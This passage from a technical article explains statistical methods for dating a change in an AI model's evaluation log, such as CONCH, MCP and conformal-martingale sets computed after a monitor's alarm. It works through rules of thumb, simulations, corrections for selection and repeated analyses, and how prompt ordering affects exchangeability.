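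Splitting the log reduces resolution and leaves less data for each task. Each candidate in the even-numbered half stands for two positions in the full log, and the method automatically keeps any positions at the ends that cannot be tested with that half. If only one output in ten goes to testing, each surviving candidate stands for about ten positions. If nine in ten go to testing, little data is left for learning the score. Hore and Ramdas tried every share from 10 to 90 per cent on simulated logs. Shares in the middle of that range gave the narrowest sets, and using too few outputs for testing was generally worse than using too many.

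The two parts can also swap roles in a second run, so that every output contributes to both learning and testing. Each run uses half the error rate, so two 97.5 per cent sets replace one 95 per cent set. The final set contains the positions that appear in both.

### Experiments on text and images

Hore and Ramdas also built logs from public collections, joining a sample of one kind to a sample of another:

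| Change | n | True ξ | 95 per cent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive to negative | 1,000 | 400 | 400 to 401 |
| Film reviews, 60 per cent positive to 40 per cent | 1,000 | 400 | 326 to 463 |
| Photographs to sketches | 800 | 350 | 350 to 351 |
| Bears to beavers, weak classifier | 1,000 | 400 | 387 to 434 |
| Bears to beavers, stronger classifier | 1,000 | 400 | 398 to 405, 408, 415 and 419 |

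The animal pictures come from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The two rows use the same network, first after 5 passes through its training data and then after 20 more. The extra training cut the set from 48 candidates to 11. Both sets contain the true changepoint, so a team can start with a rough classifier and improve it later if the first set is too wide. The team should choose a classifier by its accuracy on other data, because trying several on the log and reporting the narrowest set would invalidate the guarantee.

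Of these tests, the one on reviews is the closest to an evaluation log. The score came from DistilBERT, a small language model trained to recognise sentiment. With the same design, MCP returned positions 368 to 420 for the complete switch. For the change from 60 to 40 per cent, it returned positions 200 to 475 and four later ones, a total of 280 candidates compared with CONCH's 138.

Most of these changes are far more clear-cut than a model update, which may leave most answers as good as they were. Even the harder review test involves a shift of 20 percentage points. The sentiment model was also trained on reviews from the same collection, so it was probably better suited to its task than a classifier that a company trains on a few hundred of its own responses.

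### A rule of thumb for pass/fail logs

A team can estimate the likely width before it collects any data. Suppose the candidate t is k outputs too early, and let R be the log's probability with the change at its true position divided by its probability with the change at t. If t were the true changepoint, R would average 1, because multiplying each possible log's R by its probability under t gives its probability under the other position, and those probabilities add up to 1. Since R is never negative, it would then reach 20 at most one time in 20. A log with R above 20 is therefore evidence against t at roughly the 5 per cent level. The level is approximate because CONCH reshuffles the existing outputs rather than drawing new ones.

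Each disputed output multiplies R by f₀(x)/f₁(x). The logarithm of this factor averages to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another. For pass rates p and q it is

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the rate at which the disputed outputs really passed and q is the rate that the candidate assigns to them. After k outputs, ln R is about k × D(p, q). CONCH should therefore exclude the candidate once

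k × D(p, q) > ln(1/α)

For a 95 per cent set, ln(1/α) is ln 20, or about 3.0. A change from 60 to 40 per cent has a divergence of 0.081, which gives 3.0/0.081, or about 37 outputs on each side.

The set in the review experiment extended 74 outputs before the true changepoint and 63 after it, about twice as far as the rule predicted. Part of the reason is random variation in the disputed outputs. After 37 of them, ln R averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 2.4, so some candidates further away stay in the set. The practical score also searches for the best-fitting split in both directions. A split on either side can fit better than t by chance, which can raise the threshold from ln 20 to as much as ln 40, or 45 outputs. The classifier also made some mistakes in inferring each review's sentiment from its text.

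The simulated log at the start of this section had a divergence of 2, so the rule gives 1.5 outputs on each side. The set extended 3 outputs before the true changepoint and none after it. Doubling the rule's figure is reasonable for planning, although two logs are weak evidence for the exact factor.

A fall from 95 to 90 per cent shows why small regressions are hard to date. For candidates that are too early, the disputed outputs passed at 95 per cent, and the divergence is 0.0167. For candidates that are too late it is 0.0207. The rule gives about 180 outputs on the early side and 145 on the late side, or 360 and 290 after doubling. The next table assumes that the company grades 50 outputs a night:

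| Pass rate | Outputs before ξ | Outputs after ξ | Total after doubling | Nights at 50 a night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 per cent | 37 | 37 | 150 | 3 |
| 90 to 78 per cent | 60 | 48 | 220 | 4 |
| 95 to 90 per cent | 180 | 145 | 650 | 13 |
| 95 to 94 per cent | 3,200 | 3,000 | 12,400 | 250 |

Dating the company's own fall, from 90 to 78 per cent, takes about four nights at this rate. With only 12 questions a night, it would take about 18 nights, and the set would probably include both the provider's release and the prompt edit. A nightly test of this size can't usefully date a fall of one percentage point, because the set would cover about eight months.

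Halving the size of a fall in the pass rate makes the set roughly four times as wide. A fall from 60 to 55 per cent needs nearly 600 outputs on each side, compared with 145 to 180 for a fall from 95 to 90 per cent, because chance variation is larger when passes and failures are more evenly mixed. Using 99 per cent confidence widens the set by about half.

The rule does not account for the minimum number of arrangements, so it would predict a single candidate for the perfectly clean switch in the July log, where the 95 per cent set has three. It also works only if the log is long enough. If the change came 100 outputs before the end of the log and the rule gives 290, the set will probably run to the end.

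More detailed grades can narrow the set without extra questions. Suppose a grader gives normally distributed scores whose average shifts slightly, and the team records only whether each score is above the midpoint. This loses about 36 per cent of the divergence, so the team needs about 57 per cent more outputs to get a set of the same width. The original score is worth storing even if the dashboard shows only passes and failures.

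### Comparison with other estimators

Most existing software for finding changepoints returns a single position. To compare CONCH with these methods, Hore and Ramdas took the candidate with the largest p-value as its estimate. They simulated logs of 500 normally distributed outputs with a change after output 200 and counted how often each estimate fell within 25 positions of it. Each figure comes from 100 logs:

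| Method | Shift of 2 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH, exact distributions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| CONCH, fitted bell curves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Kernel method | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Graph-based, best of three versions | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

The kernel method looks for a split that keeps similar outputs together. The graph-based method links similar outputs and counts the links that cross each split. The random-forest method trains decision trees to tell earlier outputs from later ones.

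The comparison favours CONCH because both of its versions used the fact that the data were normally distributed, and the other methods did not. With a likelihood score, the best-fitting split always has a p-value of 1, so the CONCH estimate is in effect the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate. The table therefore mostly shows how much it helps to know the data's distribution. The two scores of 0.02 also look odd, since a random position would fall in the window about 10 per cent of the time. Those methods may often have reported no change, or one near the end of the log.

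A team that already trusts one of these methods can keep it and use CONCH to add a range with guaranteed coverage around its estimate. CONCH can use that estimate in place of the best-fitting split, as long as the program recomputes the estimate for each reshuffled log. On a log of 200 outputs with a change after output 80, the kernel method estimated 79, and the CONCH p-values were close to zero except near that position.

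### Comparison with other intervals

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared MCP with two existing kinds of confidence interval on 1,000 simulated logs of 1,000 outputs, with a target of 95 per cent. David Siegmund's interval assumes a formula for the data, in this case a bell curve. Haeran Cho and Claudia Kirch's uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, and is designed for changes in the mean. The second set of logs followed a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no mean:

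| Method | Normal data: width | Coverage | Cauchy data: width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, exact likelihood ratio | 42 | 96% | 53 | 97% |
| MCP, score for normal data | same as above | same as above | 71 | 94% |
| Siegmund | 1.3 | 100% | 1.0 | 12% |
| Cho and Kirch | 3.0 | 94% | 181 | 82% |

The older intervals are far narrower than MCP's when the formula is right. If the formula is wrong, Siegmund's interval misses the true changepoint 88 per cent of the time but stays just as narrow, so a user who saw only the interval would have no warning. MCP with the wrong score returned wider sets, but its coverage stayed close to the target. MCP's average width of 42 on normal data is surprisingly low, given that the set for the single log at the start of this section had a width of 71 and the same paper reports an average of 55 for logs half as long.

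A wrong formula is less of a risk with pass/fail grades. The pass rate fully determines the distribution of a single grade, so there is no shape to get wrong. A parametric interval is therefore a serious alternative if the outputs are independent.

CONCH-CAL turns an existing interval into one with guaranteed coverage. It takes a method that gives each position a p-value of its own, such as a bootstrap, and divides the p-value at t by the p-value at the method's best estimate. CONCH then uses this ratio as the plausibility score. Hore and Ramdas tried it on two logs of 500 outputs with a change after output 200:

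| Data | Bootstrap interval | After CONCH-CAL |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 180 to 224 | 197 to 205 |
| Laplace (more extreme values) | 140 to 258 | 196 to 202 |

Calibration made both intervals much narrower, although it usually widens intervals that are too confident. The bootstrap p-values were spread widely around the change, but their ratio ranked the orders well. Using the p-value at t alone, instead of the ratio, gave valid but much wider sets.

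Each result comes from a single log, so luck probably played a part. The Laplace change is harder to locate, and the rule of thumb gives about 17 outputs on each side, yet its set came out narrower than the other change's set. The method is also slow because the bootstrap has to run again for every reshuffle, which means about 150,000 bootstraps for 300 reshuffles at each of 499 candidates.

### What the theorems on width assume

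The coverage guarantee holds for a log of any length. The theorems on width describe what happens as the log grows without limit, and they need stronger assumptions. Hore and Ramdas prove that the share of the log in the CONCH-SPLIT set shrinks to zero with a learned likelihood ratio. They assume that:

- the outputs are independent, with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it;
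- the change stays at about the same fraction of the way through the log as the log grows;
- the log-likelihood ratio varies from output to output, but with a finite variance;
- the estimate of that ratio comes from separate data and approaches the true ratio as the data grow.

Pass/fail logs can meet these conditions if both pass rates lie strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. If the old model never failed, a single failure rules out the old regime, and the log-likelihood ratio is infinite.

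If the likelihood ratio is known exactly, a stronger result holds, and the number of candidates stays bounded however long the log becomes. Another theorem covers a change that is weaker in longer logs. The number of candidates then grows in proportion to one over the divergence, as in the rule of thumb, but the theorem does not give the rule's constant, ln(1/α).

Once a team has enough outputs from before and after the change, another year of old results hardly narrows the set. But if the team grades twice as many outputs each night, a set containing the same number of outputs covers half as many nights.

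MCP has a weaker guarantee. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values*, prove that its set also shrinks to zero as a share of the log, but the number of candidates may still grow. In simulations by Dandapanthula and Ramdas with a shift of four standard deviations, the set's average width rose from 22 to 29 to 41 as the log grew from 100 to 200 to 500 outputs, while its share of the log fell from 22 to 8 per cent.

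The proof for MCP also assumes independent outputs and a change at a fixed fraction of the log. The outputs must be numbers with continuous densities, and the ratio of the densities before and after the change must not vary too much. Pass/fail grades have no continuous density, so the theorem as stated does not apply to them, although MCP's coverage guarantee does.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also show how to learn a score. They run MCP once on the raw numbers to get a rough changepoint, estimate a smooth density on each side of it, and use the ratio of the two densities as the score. In a long enough log, the average p-value of the last output is almost the same with this score as with the true likelihood ratio. The result covers only that p-value, so it does not establish how wide the final set will be. As with CONCH-SPLIT, it is safest to learn the score from one part of the log and test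 on the other.

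## Localizing a change after an alarm

CONCH and MCP require a log whose length does not depend on its contents. Many teams instead run a monitor, a rule that checks each new output and raises an alarm when performance seems to have changed. They then try to date the change using the log up to the alarm. The length of that log depends on the outputs, so the coverage guarantee of CONCH and MCP no longer holds.

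### Why the fixed-length guarantee fails

Suppose the old version of a model never fails, the new version fails 5 per cent of the time at random, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first failure. The log then always consists of passes followed by one failure. If m outputs come after the change, the failure is always the last of them, but CONCH assigns this a probability of only 1/m. With the likelihood score, the true changepoint gets a p-value of 1/m, so the 95 per cent set excludes it whenever m is 20 or more. The new version passes its first 19 tests with probability 0.95¹⁹, so the set misses the true changepoint about 38 per cent of the time, when it should miss it at most 5 per cent of the time.

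The new version's outputs are independent and would be exchangeable in a log of fixed length, but they are not exchangeable here because the monitor's alarm determines where the log ends. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, add that conditioning on the alarm time does not make the fixed-length methods valid, because the distribution of the outputs then becomes intractable. Collecting another 100 outputs before running CONCH doesn't help either, since the first failure would then always be the 101st output from the end.

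One way round the problem is to withhold half of each night's outputs from the monitor and run CONCH on that half. If the two halves are independent, the alarm time contains no information about the order of the withheld outputs. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) describes such sample splitting as a general way to get valid intervals when analysts choose the question after looking at the data. Splitting the outputs delays the alarm, because the monitor receives only half as many each night.

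### Monitoring as a series of bets

Saha and Ramdas use the whole log instead, with a technique that began as a way to detect changes. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. As in MCP, each new output gets a conformal p-value based on its rank among the outputs so far, and these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1 if the outputs are exchangeable. A fair bet multiplies the gambler's money by a factor that averages 1 over evenly spread p-values. Saha and Ramdas use

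f(p) = 1 + λ(p − 0.5)

where λ lies between −1 and 1. A negative λ is a bet on low ranks. With λ = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The gambler has to choose λ before seeing the p-value, but can learn from earlier ones.

A martingale is a process whose next value, given everything so far, equals its present value on average. A test martingale is a martingale that starts at 1 and never falls below 0. The gambler's money is a martingale while the model's behaviour stays the same, because every bet is fair. After a change, new outputs tend to rank unusually high or low, and a gambler who bets in the right direction starts to win.

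By Ville's inequality, if the gambler starts a fair game with one unit, the chance of ever reaching c units is at most 1/c. If the gambler stops on reaching c, the average amount of money is still at most 1, and a chance above 1/c of holding c units would push that average above 1. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

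This rule becomes slow to raise an alarm in a long log. A win that multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 and a loss that multiplies it by 0.6 turn 1 unit into 0.84, so the gambler usually loses money during a long stable period and has to win it back after a change. Vovk and colleagues therefore adapted two classic rules. CUSUM raises an alarm when the money has grown by a factor of c since any earlier moment. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the growth factors since all earlier moments and raises an alarm when the sum reaches c. If nothing changes, each rule runs for at least c outputs on average before a false alarm. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) confirms that both are valid. A variant of CUSUM that replaces the p-values with conformal e-values, which measure evidence directly, can be invalid.

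The delay before a true alarm is harder to control. Nouretdinov, Vovk and Gammerman (2021), in *Conformal changepoint detection in continuous model situations*, concluded that conformal testing was efficient "at least to some degree". Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, found cases where the single-threshold rule's delay grows in proportion to the length of the stable period. Their method starts a new series of bets at every output and combines the results, so earlier losses no longer matter. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, this cut the typical delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that came latest.

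### What a guarantee can cover

Some monitors limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Others limit only how often false alarms occur, by controlling the average run length, the average number of outputs before a false alarm when nothing changes. A monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm if no change comes first. At 50 outputs a night, an average run length of 10,000 means a false alarm after 200 nights on average. Some may come much sooner, although Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's version limits the chance of one in the first 500 outputs to 500/10,000, or 5 per cent.

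Saha and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* that, for monitors with a finite average run length, no confidence set drawn from the log can guarantee 95 per cent coverage of the true changepoint at every possible location. If the change is ten years away, the monitor will almost certainly raise a false alarm first. The log then ends before the change, so no position in it can be the true changepoint.

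The guarantee therefore covers only alarms that come after the change. Write τ for the alarm time and T for the index of the first output after the change, so that T = ξ + 1. The 2026 method returns a set C with

P(T ∈ C | τ ≥ T) ≥ 1 − α − β

where α and β are the error rates of the two tests that produce the set. With α = β = 0.025, at least 95 per cent of the sets contain T, counting only alarms raised at T or later. The guarantee does not show whether a particular alarm is genuine. If the monitor also limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to ζ, the coverage over all logs is at least (1 − α − β)(1 − ζ). For ζ = 0.01 this is about 94 per cent.

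### The lower and upper sets

For each candidate t from 2 to τ, the method tests the hypothesis T = t twice. The forward test looks for a change later than t:

1. Start at Xₜ, which is the first new output if the hypothesis is true.
2. Move forward to the alarm and give each output Xⱼ a p-value, the share of the outputs from Xₜ to Xⱼ that have a lower score, with ties broken at random as in MCP.
3. Start with one unit of money and bet on each p-value in turn.
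4. Find the largest amount that the gambler held at any point up to the alarm.
5. Keep t if this amount is at most 1/(α rₜ), where rₜ is the probability that the monitor would raise no alarm before output t if nothing had changed.

The candidates that remain form the lower set. If the change came later than t, the stretch from t to the alarm starts with old outputs and ends with new ones, so the new ones tend to have unusual ranks. Suppose t is ten outputs too early and every new output scores below every old one. A gambler who waited for the change and then bet on low ranks with λ = −1 would have about 22 units on average after eleven new outputs. The gains shrink as the new outputs are increasingly ranked against each other. In practice, the time and direction of the change are unknown, so the program learns λ from the earlier p-values. It combines learners that started at different outputs,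 which helps it adapt soon after a change.

The forward test has no power against candidates later than T, because every output from such a candidate onwards is new. The backward test covers these candidates by starting at Xₜ₋₁, the last old output if T = t, and moving back to X₁, ranking each output among those it has already passed. If t is later than T, the test passes new outputs first and then old ones. The threshold is 1/(β rₜ), and the candidates that remain form the upper set. The two-sided set C contains the candidates that remain after both tests.

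Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1.5, so the gambler needs at least eight outputs to exceed 20 units. With α = 0.05, the lower set therefore always contains the last seven candidates up to the alarm, although the upper set may exclude some of them.

### Allowing for earlier false alarms

Dividing by rₜ raises the threshold. For α = 0.05 and rₜ = 0.5, the gambler needs more than 40 units to exclude t, rather than more than 20.

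This correction is necessary because the guarantee covers only the logs in which the monitor raised no alarm before the true position T. These make up a share r_T of all possible logs, because nothing has changed before T. By Ville's inequality, the forward test with the corrected threshold excludes T in at most a share α × r_T of all possible logs. Even if all these wrong exclusions fell among the logs with no alarm before T, the miss rate there would be at most α × r_T / r_T = α. With the uncorrected threshold of 20 and r_T = 0.5, it could be as high as 0.05/0.5, or 10 per cent.

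If the monitor limits the probability of a false alarm to ζ, the company can use 1 − ζ for rₜ. If the monitor uses only conformal p-values, the company can estimate rₜ by simulation. Without a change, those p-values are evenly spread whatever the model's outputs look like, so the company can run the monitor on streams of random numbers instead of real data. The estimate of rₜ is the share of streams with no alarm before t. Saha and Ramdas use 100 such streams in their experiment on normally distributed data.

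For any other monitor, such as an alert when the weekly pass rate falls below 85 per cent, the company can estimate rₜ from a separate sample of old outputs. It shuffles the sample repeatedly, runs the monitor on each shuffled version and counts how often there is no alarm before t. The sample should be at least as long as the log, because the method sets rₜ to zero for any position beyond the sample's end. The threshold at those positions is infinite, so the method cannot exclude them as candidates. An estimate of rₜ that is too low on average widens the confidence set but preserves coverage.

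A change that comes late relative to the average run length is harder to date. For a CUSUM monitor with a long average run length, r_T is about 0.37 if the change comes after one run length and about 0.05 if it comes after three. At α = 0.05, these values give thresholds of about 54 and 400 units. A longer run length lowers the thresholds but usually delays the alarm.

When a log contains no change, the sets exclude on average at most a fraction α + β of the candidates. A narrow set from a long log is therefore some evidence of a real change, as with CONCH.

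### Safely old and safely new outputs

The lower and upper sets are also useful separately. If L is the smallest candidate in the lower set, the outputs before L are old with confidence 1 − α, so the company can stop checking customer reports about them. If U is the largest candidate in the upper set, the outputs from U to the alarm are new with confidence 1 − β, and the company can use them as examples of the new behaviour when adjusting its prompt. Like the two-sided guarantee, these statements apply to alarms that come after the change.

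Saha and Ramdas illustrate the lower set with a bottling line that switches from white to red wine by mistake. Their log has 399 white wines followed by red ones, so T = 400. The score is the absolute error of a model trained on other white wines to predict a wine's quality rating. After the alarm, the 90 per cent lower set ran from 387 to 499 with two small gaps. The winery could release the first 386 bottles as white, holding back only 13 white bottles unnecessarily. The lower set gives almost no information about how late the switch could have been, which is what the upper set is for.

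A different score might have done better. Vovk and colleagues compared signed and absolute errors on the same collection of wines, using a random-forest model. Their CUSUM monitor typically needed 68 red wines to raise an alarm with the signed error, compared with 221 with the absolute error.

The lower set requires exchangeability only after the change, because the forward test of T uses only outputs from T onwards. The upper set requires it only before the change, so it stays valid if the behaviour drifts after a stable period. CONCH requires the old and new outputs to be independent of each other, but neither of these sets does.

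If rₜ is estimated by simulating the monitor with random numbers, even the lower set relies on an assumption about the old outputs, because the simulation gives the right answer only if the outputs before the change were exchangeable. Suppose the simulation gives r_T = 0.9, but the questions had been getting harder and the true chance of reaching T without an alarm was 0.3. With α = 0.05, the lower set's miss rate could then be as high as 0.05 × 0.9/0.3, or 15 per cent.

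### How narrow the sets are

Saha and Ramdas tested the two-sided set on images of handwritten digits, with T = 400 and a target of 90 per cent. When the images switched from all 3s to all 7s, the set ran from 395 to 400. In a harder test, the share of 7s rose from 20 to 80 per cent, and the set ran from 396 to 407. Each result comes from one log and relies on a classifier trained to recognise the digits.

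They also simulated normally distributed outputs with T = 500 and the same target. Each row of the table summarises 100 runs, and the average number of candidates counts only runs with at least about 31 outputs after the change:

| Shift in standard deviations | Coverage | Average number of candidates | Average delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 11 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 94% | 15 | 48 |
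| 1 | 96% | 26 | 67 |

Their 2025 method can also use knowledge of the distributions. Given both distributions exactly, its 90 per cent sets for a shift of one standard deviation contained 9 to 12 candidates on average, with a monitor that stopped after only 13 new outputs. Without any assumption about the distributions, the sets were more than twice as wide, even with five times as many new outputs.

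An early alarm can leave too little evidence to date the change. With a shift of two standard deviations and T = 4,500, one CUSUM monitor raised its alarm after 46 new outputs on average, and the sets contained 131 candidates. A monitor with a threshold five times as high raised its alarm after 58, and its sets contained 9 candidates. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of the higher threshold, because the first average leaves out runs with fewer than about 34 new outputs and the second leaves out runs with fewer than about 50.

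### Reporting a set only after a detection

Selection can also weaken the guarantee in a log of fixed length. Suppose the company first tests for a change and computes a confidence set only if it detects one. The set misses the true changepoint with probability at most α, so the chance of both a detection and a miss is also at most α. Dividing by the chance of a detection gives

P(miss | detection) ≤ α / P(detection)

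With α = 0.05 and a detection probability of 0.5, up to 10 per cent of the reported sets may not contain the true time of the change. If the detection probability is only 0.1, the limit rises to 50 per cent.

This is the same calculation as for rₜ, but the correction is harder to apply. The company can simulate its monitor's behaviour when nothing changes, but the probability of detecting a change depends on the change's size, which is unknown. If the company knows that its test detects changes of this kind at least half the time, a 97.5 per cent set keeps the miss rate at or below 5 per cent. Otherwise, it can report the set whether or not the test detects a change, with "no change" as one of the candidates, or use half of the outputs to detect the change and the other half to date it.

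### Choosing the worst of forty metrics

A company that tracks forty metrics may date the change in whichever metric fell most. An unlucky run of failures can both make a metric look worst and shift its apparent changepoint, so the confidence set for that metric is more likely to miss the true changepoint than one for a metric chosen in advance. Neufeld and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulations that estimated the average of whichever candidate had scored highest. Ordinary 90 per cent intervals contained the right value 89 per cent of the time when the candidates differed strongly, 78 per cent when they differed moderately, and less than 1 per cent when they did not differ at all.

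The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of metrics. For forty metrics, 0.05/40 is 0.00125, so the company should report a 99.875 per cent set for the metric it chooses. The chance that any of the forty sets would miss is then at most 5 per cent, so this limit holds for whichever one the company reports. Each set should include "no change", because the metric that looks worst may not have changed. By the rule of thumb for pass/fail logs, the set will be a little over twice as wide as a 95 per cent set. CONCH also needs at least 799 random reshuffles per candidate to exclude anything at this level, compared with 19 for a 95 per cent set.

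Even with this correction, the miss rate can be higher when the company picks the wrong metric. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, where one candidate was truly the best, Bonferroni intervals with a 90 per cent target succeeded 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent of the time when another candidate won by chance.

If the company reports several metrics, it can use a less strict rule for some kinds of interval. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2022) multiplies the Bonferroni error rate by the number of intervals reported. For ten metrics out of forty, each interval gets an error rate of 0.0125, and on average at most 5 per cent of the reported intervals miss the true value. The rule works however the company chose the ten, but it requires intervals based on e-values, which average at most 1 under the hypothesis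 being tested. The gambler's final amount of money is an e-value, but the largest amount held along the way is not. Bonferroni is therefore the safer choice for the post-alarm sets, and for CONCH, which uses p-values.

### Rerunning the analysis every week

A company that runs CONCH every Monday on a growing log gets a valid 95 per cent set each time, but the chance that at least one set misses the true change can be well above 5 per cent. If the company waits for a week when the set points to the provider's release, it may be picking one of the sets that missed. For ten planned analyses, the Bonferroni correction gives each an error rate of 0.5 per cent. If the number of analyses isn't fixed in advance, the company can give the k-th one an error rate of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5 per cent for the first, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.42 per cent for the third. The total never exceeds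 5 per cent.

The post-alarm sets need no such correction when the company keeps grading outputs after the alarm. Ville's inequality limits the gambler's money in the forward test of T at every time after T, including times after the alarm. The backward test of T uses only outputs before T, so later outputs do not affect it. The company can therefore update the set every week, and the same guarantee covers all the updates together. It has to keep the same score, estimates of rₜ and random tie-breaks, and consider only candidates up to the alarm. New outputs can then remove candidates from the set but never add any, so the company can raise an alarm early and narrow the set later. The updates have to stop if the company rolls the model back, because outputs after the rollback belong to another regime.

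## When prompts break exchangeability

CONCH compares a log with shuffled versions of itself, so every order within a regime must have been equally likely. Whether this holds depends mostly on how the prompts entered the log, and a company can often check it without looking at the grades.

The coverage proof works for any collection of reshuffles that meets three conditions: no reshuffle moves an output across the candidate changepoint, doing two reshuffles in a row gives another one in the collection, and, at the true changepoint, no reshuffle alters the joint distribution of the log. Depending on the log, the company can therefore shuffle single outputs, whole nights, or only the answers to the same prompt.

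### A fixed benchmark run every night

Suppose the company sends the same 200 prompts every night, ordered from easy to hard. The old version passes the first 160 and fails the last 40, while the new version passes only the first 150. If every grade counts as a separate observation, a streak of 150 passes follows the true changepoint. Each pass is 0.80/0.75 times as probable under the old pass rate as under the new one, so a split placed after the streak fits the log about 16,000 times better than the true split. Almost no reshuffle contains a split with that large an advantage. CONCH therefore excludes the true changepoint every time, even though the model behaved consistently before and after it.

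The company can avoid this by treating each night as one observation. The prompts then keep their order within the night, and only whole nights change places. The observation can be the night's pass rate or the full list of 200 grades.

A log of nights has fewer observations, but each one is more informative. If the 200 grades are independent and each passes with probability 0.8, the nightly pass rate has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. A fall from 80 to 75 per cent is then a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. For normally distributed scores, the divergence in the rule of thumb is half the square of the shift:

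| Fall in pass rate | Shift in standard deviations | Nights on each side | Total after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 75 per cent | 1.8 | 2 | 8 |
| 80 to 78 per cent | 0.7 | 12 | 48 |
| 80 to 79 per cent | 0.35 | 48 | 190 |

A fall to 75 per cent can be dated to within about four days either side, but for a fall to 79 per cent the set would cover about six months, which is too wide to be useful.

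The table is somewhat pessimistic, because the prompts in a fixed benchmark differ in difficulty. Suppose 140 prompts always pass, 20 always fail and 40 pass half the time. The average is still 80 per cent, but only 40 prompts vary from night to night, so the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points. But anything that affects a whole night, such as an overloaded server, makes the pass rate vary more.

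### Outputs that come in groups

The same problem arises when a test asks several questions about one passage, or when a company sends each prompt several times a night. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, warns against pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one thing as independent evidence. The design effect measures how much precision this costs:

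design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here k is the average number of outputs in a group, and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same group. Ten responses to one prompt with a correlation of 0.9 have a design effect of 9.1, so together they carry little more information than one independent response. The correct standard error is then about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites ratios above three for repeated sampling of the same question.

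*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a group's scores as one observation if they are perfectly correlated and as separate observations if they are uncorrelated. This correction needs many groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum, and a false positive rate of 8 to 12 per cent for tests at the 5 per cent level with 11 to 20 groups. Bowyer and colleagues also include clustered questions among the cases where standard intervals fail. CONCH has no minimum number of groups if it treats each group as one observation and the groups are exchangeable. With few groups, its confidence set is wide but still has the stated coverage.

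*GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the right unit to shuffle depends on the sampling method, not on correlation alone. If the company picks whole passages at random, each with five questions, it can shuffle the passages but not the individual questions. If it picks single questions at random from a large pool, it can shuffle them individually, even if some share a passage.

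### Prompts in random order

Sending prompts in random order makes individual outputs exchangeable by design. Suppose the company writes 3,000 questions, shuffles the list once and sends the next 50 each night for 60 nights. Each hard question is then equally likely to fall on any night.

Hore and Ramdas assume that the outputs before the change are independent of those after it, and this design breaks that assumption. If most of the easy questions happen to come up in the first month, mostly hard ones remain for the second.

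The coverage guarantee still holds. Its proof starts from the fact that, at the true changepoint ξ, the reshuffled log π(X) has the same distribution as X for every split permutation π, and the rest is a counting argument. Independence is enough to establish this equality in distribution, but so is a single random shuffle of the questions.

For example, suppose a list has four questions, with A and B easy and C and D hard, and the model changes after the second question. All 24 orders of the list are equally likely. If A and B come first, C and D must come afterwards, so the two sides are dependent. But the orders ABCD, BACD, ABDC and BADC are still equally likely. A split permutation turns one of these lists into another and never moves a question to the other version of the model.

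CONCH therefore doesn't need independence when the list of questions is shuffled, and the post-alarm sets of Saha and Ramdas never need it. Independence does matter for CONCH if the company shuffles the list once and reuses that order in the second month. Each month's outputs are exchangeable on their own, but the two months' orders match, and a split permutation destroys the match. The CONCH guarantee then fails for single outputs.

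A new random order each night isn't enough either, if every night uses the same 200 prompts. Each prompt then appears exactly once a night, but shuffling outputs across nights could put the same prompt twice in one night and leave it out of another. The company can still safely shuffle whole nights. To shuffle single outputs, it should either shuffle the prompts for the entire period as one list or pick every prompt independently from the pool.

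Random prompts also add variation. In the example with 140 easy prompts, the nightly pass rate had a standard deviation of 1.6 points with a fixed benchmark. With 200 prompts drawn at random from a large pool with the same mixture, it would be 2.8 points, and the confidence set would be about three times as wide. The company can recover much of the lost precision by storing the prompt with each grade and using a score that adjusts for the prompt's difficulty. A failure on a prompt that the old version almost always passed then counts as stronger evidence of a change than a failure on a difficult one.

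### Shuffling dates within each prompt

A fixed benchmark produces a grid of answers with one row per night and one column per prompt. Shuffling whole nights moves entire rows. The company could instead shuffle each column separately, so that answers from the same night can move to different nights. As before, no answer crosses the candidate date.

This version is derived from Hore and Ramdas's proof but is not one of their theorems. It is valid if all outputs are independent and each output's distribution depends only on its prompt and regime. Then, within each side of the true changepoint, every ordering of a column's outputs is equally likely. Because the columns are independent, every combination of these orderings is also equally likely, so the usual counting argument applies.

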